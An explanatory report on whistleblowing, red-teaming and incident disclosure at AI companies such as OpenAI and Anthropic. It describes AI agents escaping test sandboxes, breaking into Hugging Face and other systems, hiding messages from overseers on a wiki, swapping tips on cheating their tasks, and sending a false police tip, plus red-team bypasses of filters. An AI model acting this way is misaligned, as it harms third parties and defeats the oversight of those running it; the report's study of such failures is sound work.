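# Whistleblowing and Safety Culture at AI Developers

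## What is a dangerous finding, and who learns of it first?

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, look for dangers in those models before and after release. The people who do this work are often the first to learn that a model could help someone make a weapon, or that it has broken into a computer system nobody told it to access. Some of what they learn reaches regulators, journalists and the public, and some stays inside the company. Whistleblowing means reporting danger or wrongdoing known through one's work to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people in an organisation report and act on danger. Both start with a dangerous finding, which is evidence from testing or internal use that a model has caused or could cause serious harm, or that a safeguard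 does not work.

### The people who look for danger

Much of the work is called red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously in order to find its faults before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) described how OpenAI organised it at the time. Staff first decided which dangers to look for and which version of the model to give testers. They could choose a version without safeguards to see what the model could do, or a finished version to see what a user could get out of it. Testers then wrote prompts, read the answers, and recorded each exchange with a category, a risk rating and their reasons for the rating. Staff compared these records with the company's rules on acceptable output. If no rule covered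 a case, they had to write one or change how the model should behave. Some of the prompts became automatic tests for later models.

Internal safety evaluators also run standard sets of tasks and score the results. One set, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs it without some of the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability.

Many testers are not on the company's staff. The Financial Times (2023) reported that OpenAI hired 50 academics and experts to test GPT-4. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent. After he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it found a place to make the compound. Some testers are new to the work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, some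 at technology companies and others at specialist firms or universities. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a company's models or reviews its evidence but is not employed by the company. Strictly speaking, this includes hired experts like White, who give their results to the company. It also includes bodies that publish under their own name, such as the research organisation METR and the British government's AI Security Institute.

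### Capability, misbehaviour and failed safeguards

Most red-teamers look for capabilities that could help someone do harm. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman described finding one. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before release. One evening in summer 2025, the chatbot explained how to alter a notorious pathogen so that known treatments would fail, and then how to release it in a public transit system. Relman was shaken enough to go for a walk. A tester will usually be the first person to learn of such a capability in an unreleased model.

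It takes longer to judge how serious the finding is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the newspaper that the conversations scientists had shared with it lacked the detail needed to cause harm. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could follow such instructions, but worried about AI in experienced hands. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought that some of the advice on logistics could help skilled biologists, whose main difficulty is often turning a virus into a weapon. A capability finding is therefore a judgement about how much an answer would help a particular sort of person. Counting bad answers is not enough to make that judgement, because a higher count can simply mean that the company tested more widely. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) makes this point about counts, and it applies equally to biology.

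A model can also cause harm without a malicious user, and can do so while it is being tested. The best-documented case is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which OpenAI described in a technical report. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The model chiefly responsible was internal-only, meaning that OpenAI used it but had not released it, and was running as many separate agents (copies that carry out long tasks with software tools).

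In May these agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's network. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent doing this and other agents accessing the internet against the rules. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of Artifactory. The company repaired what it could and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Up to that point, this was a near miss for the outside world, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Between July 11 and July 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to their test.

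OpenAI's employees had the early signs, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the notes meant. Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the break-in before OpenAI did, and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 without yet knowing which model had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to the break-in and informed Hugging Face on July 20, and went public on July 21. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

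Outside evaluators can also find misbehaviour before it hurts anyone. In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tampered with other people's software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Another dangerous finding is that a safeguard has failed. A safeguard may be the model's training to refuse certain requests, a filter on its answers, or the sealed computer environment (a "sandbox") in which a company tests it. For instance, testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that they could get past its block on sexual content by describing things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. After release, the first person to learn that a filter has failed may be the user who got past it, and that user has little reason to tell anyone. Employees are next to learn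 of it, if they are monitoring the model's answers. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI's employees kept finding troubling answers after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. Some users had received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell any authority, and no law required it to.

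A single event can belong under all of these headings. The Hugging Face intrusion was misbehaviour, it happened because a sandbox failed, and it gave OpenAI unwelcome proof of what its models could do.

### An invented example

Suppose that Ruth, a biologist, tests models for safety at an AI company in California. The company will release a new model in nine days. Ruth asks the model for help with a dangerous piece of virus work. After she rewords the request twice, the model corrects the step at which, in her experience, untrained people fail. She gets the same help in six of ten more tries. Nobody has been harmed, but Ruth is fairly sure that the result matters. She is less sure how much, because an expert may see more in an answer than a novice could use.

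The nine days are realistic. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen estimates that OpenAI began recruiting testers about seven months before it launched GPT-4 in 2023. By July 2026, some outside testers were getting days instead of the weeks they once had, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

| Whom Ruth could tell | What they could do |
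|---|---|
| Her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Repeat the test, ask a second biologist, take the matter higher, or close it |
| The company's leaders | Delay the release, strengthen the safeguards, or accept the risk |
| An outside evaluator already testing the model | Try to reproduce the result and report on it, as far as its agreement with the company allows |
| A lawyer | Advise her which reports the law protects, before she makes one |
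| The California Attorney General or a federal authority | Look into whether the company is endangering the public or breaking the law |
| The European AI Office, if the company offers the model in Europe | Ask the company for information, or for access to test the model |
| A journalist | Consult other experts, put questions to the company, and publish |

Only the company's leaders can decide to wait, and they may already have promised to. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a promise to halt deployment if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready. Such a promise has legal force in California. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains to laboratory staff that under SB 53, the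 state's law on the largest AI models, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to one million dollars per violation. Ruth's result may therefore be evidence that a release would break a binding commitment.

If Ruth were a contract tester, she would have less information to act on. Relman learned that the company had added some safeguards after his tests, and he thought them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the company. Contract testers may also lack control over how their results are rated and reported. Google DeepMind's outside testers choose their own methods but hand over their raw data, and the company's experts then rate the severity and write the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

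### Whistleblowing, leaking, publication and private notice

If Ruth reports her result because she fears for the public, she is whistleblowing, whether she tells the Attorney General or her supervisor, although few people would use so dramatic a word for telling a supervisor. Her report is not necessarily a protected disclosure, for which the law forbids her employer to punish her. That depends on who she is, what she reports and whom she tells.

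Leaking means passing on confidential information without permission, usually to the press. The word describes how the information got out and implies nothing about danger. An employee who sends a reporter the company's product plans is only leaking. If Ruth sends a reporter her test results, she is leaking too, but she may also be whistleblowing, since publicity can force a company to act. Readers of a news story often cannot tell whether a leak was also whistleblowing. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, pointed out that the Wall Street Journal's sources included current and former employees of the major AI companies, but that alone does not show what permission any of them had or what they had signed.

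When a company itself decides to release a finding, that is publication rather than whistleblowing. OpenAI (2026), the July 21 statement about the Hugging Face intrusion, is an example, because the company chose the timing and wording. OpenAI had already privately notified some of those affected. It told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's product Artifactory on July 6, fifteen days before it told the public. Private notice lets the recipient repair a system or change its passwords. It would do little in Ruth's case, because a dangerous virus puts everyone at risk.

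### Findings that are dangerous to publish

A full account of Ruth's result would include the virus, her prompts and the model's answers, and anyone who read it could use it. Ahmad and colleagues list this among the risks of red-teaming, because a tester who reveals a little-known way around a safeguard may speed up its misuse. The New York Times left out the name of Relman's pathogen at his request. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has tested several companies' chatbots, considered some of his conversations too dangerous to share. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a statute protecting every public disclosure about advanced models could endanger the public by helping hostile actors reproduce a dangerous capability.

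Computer security researchers can partly solve this problem by telling the maker of the faulty software, waiting for a repair and then publishing. Hugging Face, for example, closed the holes in its own system before describing them. A dangerous finding in biology can't be repaired this way. Ruth's company can train the model to refuse her question, but a laboratory procedure that works will keep working, and older models may still answer. When The New York Times asked Anthropic's Claude about a microbe that attacks crops, the model refused and suggested switching to an earlier version, which then gave a detailed answer. Anthropic said that the suggestion to switch was deliberate, because its older models were less likely to give harmful information.

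Readers cannot check a finding when its substance is kept secret. The newspaper dealt with this by showing the transcripts to seven experts and printing their opinions. A company could similarly report that its model gives real help with a dangerous biological task, say how many specialists agreed and what it changed as a result, and leave out the organism and the prompts. But companies also have reputations to protect, which Ren and colleagues describe as a strong incentive against disclosing red-teaming results. Redaction is the removal of material from a report before publication, usually at the company's request. Readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company's reputation, so someone outside the company has to see the original.

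### The routes out

- **Company publication.** A system card is the document a company publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report is a company's written assessment of the dangers of its models, including those it uses only internally. Companies also publish on particular incidents and on misuse by customers: in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, as Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, recounted.
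- **Outside evaluators.** They can test a model or check the company's evidence, but before release they generally depend on the company for access. A few are embedded evaluators, who work for weeks or months on the company's premises with access to internal material.
- **Governments.** Some reports come from companies, because the law requires them, and some from employees.
- **Employees who speak for themselves.** They may go to an authority or to the press. They risk retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment for making a report, and many have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids revealing confidential information.

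## How does a safety concern travel inside an AI company?

Ruth, the biologist in the invented example, has a worrying result and nine days until the release. Most concerns like hers start in everyday work, such as in a message to a supervisor or a question at a launch meeting. If that fails, she can turn to formal channels. OpenAI's are the easiest to follow because its 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is public.

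### The line manager

Ruth's supervisor decides whether anyone else needs to see the result. OpenAI prefers concerns about its models to start in discussion among people who know the project, because judging them takes a lot of context. It expects managers to listen and to pass problems on promptly. Microsoft's *How to report a concern* similarly says managers should send concerns about ethics or misconduct to a central investigations office, though they may settle performance problems themselves.

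The supervisor may also be responsible for meeting the launch date. They can reasonably ask for more tests or doubt a result that appeared in six out of ten tries, but with nine days left, either response can leave the concern unresolved at launch. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it in good faith and after real debate. If they did, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This is sensible advice, but a supervisor can easily use it to end the discussion.

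A contract tester may have an extra step, because OpenAI asks contract staff to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. OpenAI relies on that employer to pass the report on.

### The safety team

The team that runs the safety tests can repeat Ruth's work and bring in a second biologist. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group then judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders can override the group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, recommends that OpenAI remove that power.

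Safety staff have less reason than a launch manager to hurry a release. But they chose the tests and built the safeguards, so reporting a failure can mean reporting on their own work. They can also misread what they find, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face break-in. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update by campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the agents' activity crashed the server that held their notes to one another. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the notes, and three days later the agents found another way to communicate. The monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

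No one had to suppress a warning for this one to stall. Staff repaired the server without seeing what the notes meant.

### The officer responsible for the safety framework

Some companies name an executive to receive reports that the company is breaking its own safety framework. At Anthropic, the framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy and the executive is the Responsible Scaling Officer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, described this arrangement in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about the officer's own conduct went to the company's president.

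An officer of this kind understands the framework and has the authority to act on it. However, Ruth may be asking him to reverse a judgement he helped make, and both he and the president are executives of a company that earns money from releases. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, and gave OpenAI and Google full marks.

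A concern can also stall because of how the framework is worded. Frameworks cover certain dangers above set thresholds, and the officer may conclude in good faith that Ruth's result falls below the threshold. Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of the framework, and the company keeps its broader whistleblowing policy internal. In February 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which would suit someone as unsure as Ruth.

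Meta was still writing its equivalent in mid-2026. It told the Future of Life Institute that reports about its framework or about catastrophic risk would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

### The hotline

Ruth may not want her supervisor to know that she has taken her concern further. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports at any hour. Its Compliance department manages the line and can reply to reporters without learning who they are. California now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel. In practice, people may still be able to identify a reporter. If only three people at Ruth's company test models on virus work, her colleagues will probably guess that she made the report.

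Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance decides how to treat a report. If the report alleges misconduct, an investigator collects documents and interviews people. OpenAI aims to acknowledge such a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days.

A report that a model is dangerous is handled differently. Compliance asks subject experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are and close the matter, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. Under the policy, this process "is not considered a formal investigation" and has no deadline. Compliance only has to tell the reporter when the review is over.

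Ruth's result would be handled the second way. If she could show that someone was intentionally breaking the company's safety policies, her report would count as an allegation of misconduct and be assigned an investigator. Even then, the 30-day update could arrive three weeks after the release.

In a memo that GeekWire published, Microsoft told staff that it too was adding a way to report concerns about how it develops and deploys its technology. People Matters' *Facing internal revolt, Microsoft launches tool to expose misuse of tech* reported that the channel, Trusted Technology Review, accepts anonymous reports and followed months of controversy over contracts and military links.

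An employee and a company can disagree about whether internal reporting is enough. In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones wrote to regulators and to Microsoft's board about harmful images from the company's AI image generator. Microsoft replied that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to him (Fortune, 2024).

### The board

The board of directors can overrule the executives. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee matters most for safety. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments about the committee's role. The committee oversees how the business develops and releases models, and it can require further safeguards or halt a release. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's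 mission, not shareholders' profits.

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said that its requests for more data had delayed other models and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were or what worried the committee. It has also not explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

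OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has limited independence and resources relative to its powers. Not For Private Gain points out that the members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 it found no public evidence that they had their own staff. Every member except Kolter also sits on the board of the business. OpenAI promised that within a year of the restructuring it would have a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and after ten months it had not named one. Not For Private Gain wants the attorneys general to press OpenAI harder, but the facts it cites about membership are easy to check.

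Ruth could not be sure of reaching such a committee. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff may report to a board member or committee, but its policy lists no director among the reporting channels. Under the procedure for AI safety concerns, Compliance decides whether to tell the committee about a report. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

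Other companies have no publicly known close equivalent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, chooses some of the company's directors, but that power does not extend to particular releases. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release against the executives' wishes. The recipients in Meta's planned procedure appear to be managers. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

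### What the companies promise

The table draws on the companies' documents and their answers to two surveys, one in the 2026 index and an earlier one by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026, so most of their entries are based on what they told the institute.

| Company | Who may report | Anonymous reports | Who receives reports | Promise of no retaliation | Feedback to the reporter | Access to the board |
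|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (policy published) | Employees, contractors and others who provide services; former staff only under the EU appendix | Yes | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance, Integrity Line | Yes | Misconduct: acknowledgement in 2 business days, update in 30 days. AI safety: notice when the review ends | Through Compliance; direct according to the survey |
| Anthropic (policy published for its safety framework only) | Employees and directors; the survey adds contractors and former staff | Yes, through an outside supplier's system | Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version); the survey lists others | Yes | No deadline found | Yes, according to the survey |
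| Google DeepMind (no policy published; Google's code of conduct is public) | Employees and contractors; former staff through fewer channels | Yes | Ethics officer, Compliance, Legal, HR, an outside party | Yes | Acknowledgement in 7 days, updates in 30, outcome in 90 | Yes, according to the survey |
| Meta (no policy published; code of conduct is public) | Employees, former staff and contractors | Yes, in its planned AI procedure | Integrity line; senior AI managers under the planned procedure | Yes | No deadline found | No separate channel found |
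| Microsoft (public reporting page) | Employees, customers and other outsiders | Yes, where national law allows | Managers, HR, Finance, Legal, investigations office | Yes, for employees | No deadline on the page | None on the page |
| xAI (no policy published) | Employees; terms for contractors and former staff not public | Yes, with no technical protection specified | Managers, HR, Legal | Yes, with no list of forbidden acts | No deadline | None listed |

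The institute scored these arrangements out of ten but did not grade Microsoft's. Anthropic received 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, which all scored 0.5 or lower.

Small differences between these scores mean little. Google's score depends heavily on survey answers that outsiders can't check. The institute gave Google no marks for acknowledging reports within seven days, although Google had claimed to do so. It also gave OpenAI no marks for two-way anonymous messages, although OpenAI's policy offers them.

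### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 people and organisations have signed its call. At the launch, Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German organisation that hosts AIWI, named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that had not published theirs. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, after a scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025.

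*AI Companies*, AIWI's campaign statement, demands that companies publish their whistleblowing policies, so that employees can compare protections before they need them and outsiders can find the gaps. It also demands evidence of how the system works in practice: how many reports arrive, how many are anonymous, how many reporters complain of retaliation or later leave, and how satisfied they are. AIWI argues that a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets, and points out that ASML, Heineken and ABN Amro publish theirs. It concedes that a published policy can still be bad.

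AIWI also reviewed OpenAI's policy in detail. The published version (OpenAI, 2024) was three pages long and gave the legal team a large role. AIWI sent the company 13 recommendations. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy, so not all of the later changes can be credited to AIWI. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) found that the new version met eight of the 13 at least in part. AIWI praised the central role of Compliance, the separate category for AI safety concerns and the new deadlines, though these apply only to misconduct.

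The policy still has serious gaps for someone in Ruth's position. She could not appeal if Compliance closed her case. The policy does not establish how independent Compliance is of the executives, or whether the promise of no retaliation gives her any rights she could enforce in court beyond those she already has by law. Only the EU appendix requires the company to get a reporter's consent before revealing who they are. AIWI also found no commitment to measure how well the system works.

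### How often do people use the channels, and do they trust them?

No large AI developer publishes regular figures on either question, and the Future of Life Institute gave none of the nine companies any marks for measuring effectiveness. Anthropic has informally shared some information about the use of its channel in a review with METR. Other industries disclose more. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

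The evidence on trust comes mainly from AIWI's interviews and an anonymous survey of insiders. AIWI says a large share of its interviewees did not know of or did not understand their company's reporting system, but gives no percentage. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected using it to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. People who contact a whistleblower charity may be unusually worried, so these answers cannot show how common such fears are. Employees also watch what happens to colleagues. For example, OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she had opposed a planned product feature, though the company gave a different reason.

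Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could fill this gap with an anonymous staff survey, which they could run in a week. The Future of Life Institute suggests such a survey, with a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

### Should Ruth report internally first?

The best reason to raise a concern internally first is speed. A colleague can rerun Ruth's test the same afternoon, on the right version of the model, while a regulator would first have to learn what the test was. Her colleagues also know which safeguards the company plans to add before release. An internal report keeps the virus and the prompts among people who already have access to them.

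Some evidence from other industries suggests that internal reports do good. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. But this is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding fines.

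The main argument against relying on the channel is that it belongs to the company. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, warns that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest and need not tell the government. The company also learns from a report who is unhappy and what they know. If Ruth goes no further, she may have less legal protection than she expects. The US Supreme Court held in the Digital Realty case that the anti-retaliation protection in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, does not cover people who report only internally.

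Most people raise concerns internally first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays awards to whistleblowers whose information leads to successful enforcement. According to its 2021 report to Congress, which AIWI cites, about three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise their concerns within their organisations. This figure doesn't measure how often internal reporting works, because an employee whose manager fixes the problem usually has no reason to go to the SEC.

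According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented involved people who had reported internally first. This is partly because most people start by reporting internally, and an employer can punish only a report that it knows about. Ruth therefore cannot estimate her risk of punishment from this figure without also knowing how many people reported internally and suffered no retaliation.

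She can use more than one route. OpenAI's policy lets staff go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company, and a tester with nine days left may not want to wait for Compliance to finish its review. AIWI advises insiders with a high-stakes concern to see an independent lawyer before raising it, even inside the company.

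## What do AI companies publish about their own findings?

Ruth's result could become public even if she does nothing more, because her company will publish a system card when it releases the model. The card might describe her result in full, reduce it to a vague sentence or leave it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, covers the models' responses to requests that break the company's rules and the risk that the models behave in ways their developers did not intend.

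A risk report is closer to an argument. Anthropic (2025), an early pilot risk report, opens with the conclusion that the company's models as of summer 2025 did not pose a significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions. The rest of the document defends that conclusion.

### How a test result becomes a passage

Suppose Ruth writes up her result and her team leader combines it with the work of other testers. A biosecurity specialist removes the virus's name and the prompts. Someone else condenses the rest into two paragraphs, which lawyers and executives read before release. Each of them can have a good reason to shorten the passage. The published version may say only that expert testers received some help with virology and that the company considers the risk acceptable. Both statements could be true, but readers would have no way to check them.

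Haste can leave gaps in what AI companies publish about their safety tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) report in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that many in-house teams and outside evaluators run and review chemical and biological tests under intense time pressure, because companies write the reports to commercial deadlines. They found that reports frequently omit basic facts about method. For example, OpenAI tested its o3 model on a published biology test but changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended. That probably improved the test, but readers can't compare the score with earlier ones unless the company documents such changes carefully.

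### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. Ruth's result came from red-teaming, so the standard does not strictly cover it, but many of its considerations still apply.

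However, her company could turn her question into a benchmark of 50 similar ones. The table gives an invented example of what the system card would then have to disclose under six of STREAM's criteria.

| What a report should state | Ruth's benchmark (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Which results would show that the danger is present or absent | Above 60% counts as serious help; below 30% rules it out |
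| The exact model version, and the safeguards active during the test | The release version, tested with safeguards on and off |
| The number of runs and the uncertainty | Ten runs per question; average 58%, give or take 5 points |
| How people did on the same test, and who they were | Twelve virologists with internet access averaged 55% |
| How long staff had to interpret the results before release | Nine days |
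| Any notable disagreement about what the results mean | Two of the five biologists who reviewed the results wanted to delay the release |

The row on safeguards matters because a company that tests its model only with safeguards on can make it look less dangerous than it would be once someone gets past them. The human comparison matters because a score "above human average" means little if the humans were not experts. The last two rows would be the most awkward for Ruth's company. Readers would learn from them that the company had little time and that its own specialists disagreed, neither of which they could work out from the scores.

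Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company leave them out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement. Ruth's company could then keep the virus secret without asking readers to trust it on everything.

The criteria are also useful outside biology. On September 9, 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In a simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic named all three models and warned that behaviour in a simulation might not carry over to the real world. Its summary gives neither the number of attempts nor a margin of error, so readers of the summary cannot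 judge how reliable the percentages are. Anthropic also released the transcript of what Claude Mythos 5 did in the original incident, which STREAM does not require.

STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are, and a company cannot report what it does not know. According to the news site SOFX, Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic based much of its confidence on the model's similarity to earlier ones that many people had used without trouble. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. The break-in doesn't refute the report's conclusion, since Anthropic found no sign that the model had goals beyond its task, but it was relevant evidence that Anthropic lacked when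 it wrote the report.

### Four dates for every incident

Incidents can happen between an AI company's scheduled system cards and risk reports. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the company publishes risk reports every three to six months and now wants to publish separate reports on model behaviour more often.

Four dates help readers judge any such report: when the event happened, when the developer detected it, when the developer told those affected, and when the public learned of it. A company can be quick at one step and slow at another. Each interval in the table runs from the previous step unless the entry gives another starting point. All dates are in 2026.

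| Incident | Event | Developer detected it | Developer told those affected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Alert July 19; link to the break-in July 20 (7 days after it ended) | July 20 (same day) | Hugging Face July 16; OpenAI July 21 (1 day) |
| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki | May 24–July 2 | Not disclosed; outside researchers infer June | No public date | Outside researchers September 4 (103 days after the first successful edit) |
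| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | From April | July 24 (about 3 months after the earliest) | July 27 (3 days); one organisation not yet reached by July 30 | Anthropic July 30 (3 days) |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August (about 7 months) | By September 9 | Anthropic September 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 (72 days) | October 7 (9 days) | Anthropic October 9 (2 days) |

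The table can include only incidents that somebody made public, so it may well understate how long companies usually take.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, was the first to make it public, on July 16. It had already reported the break-in to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether its own data was safe.

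OpenAI published one day after it found out that its own agents were responsible. The delay was much longer counting from the early warnings, which came on May 26 and June 27, 56 and 24 days before the announcement. OpenAI has since accepted that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI released details in stages. Its July 21 statement offered "preliminary findings" and described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later, the company clarified that it had never intended to release that model and disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on other services. The public first heard about the agents' message board on August 5, when OpenAI staff spoke at a security conference. OpenAI's full technical report followed on August 26, alongside a separate study by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had limited the scope of that study to one week in July.

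By then, Hugging Face's own technical account had been public for four weeks. Forlini (2026) compared it with OpenAI's report in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report was nearly all prose, with a timeline at the end, and it left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Those instructions would help an outsider judge how far the agents had departed from what their developers asked.

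### The German-language website

DseWiki is a little-used German site about programming that anyone can edit. In May and June, OpenAI's agents turned it into a message board, where they swapped tips on cheating at their assigned tasks. The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on May 11 and succeeded on May 24, according to the technology site tbreak. By June 19 a moderator was deleting their pages. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the activity fell to zero on June 22, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, and that there was a last burst of edits on July 1 and 2.

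Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August while searching the internet for stray AI agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits, and about half the accounts had names suggesting a link with OpenAI. The researchers gave their findings to Reuters, which published the story on September 4. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that.

In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite two people who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the hijacking weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that OpenAI knew in June, because the edits stopped after visits to the site from addresses linked to the company. If they are right and OpenAI knew by June 22, it said nothing in public for 74 days. Their inference rests on server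 logs and timing. OpenAI could confirm or correct it by giving a date, but its public statement did not include one. In a letter of September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI for the date and why it had not disclosed the incident.

Some officials may have known before the public did. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not give the date. In the United States, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found agents' messages on several more websites within days of the Reuters story.

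### Claude's break-ins and the false police tip

OpenAI's July announcement led Anthropic to look for similar problems. On July 23, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By July 24 it had found three incidents, and six days later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

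Anthropic quickly disclosed the incidents it found, but the earliest dated from April. Nobody had looked for them until a competitor's embarrassment prompted the company to search.

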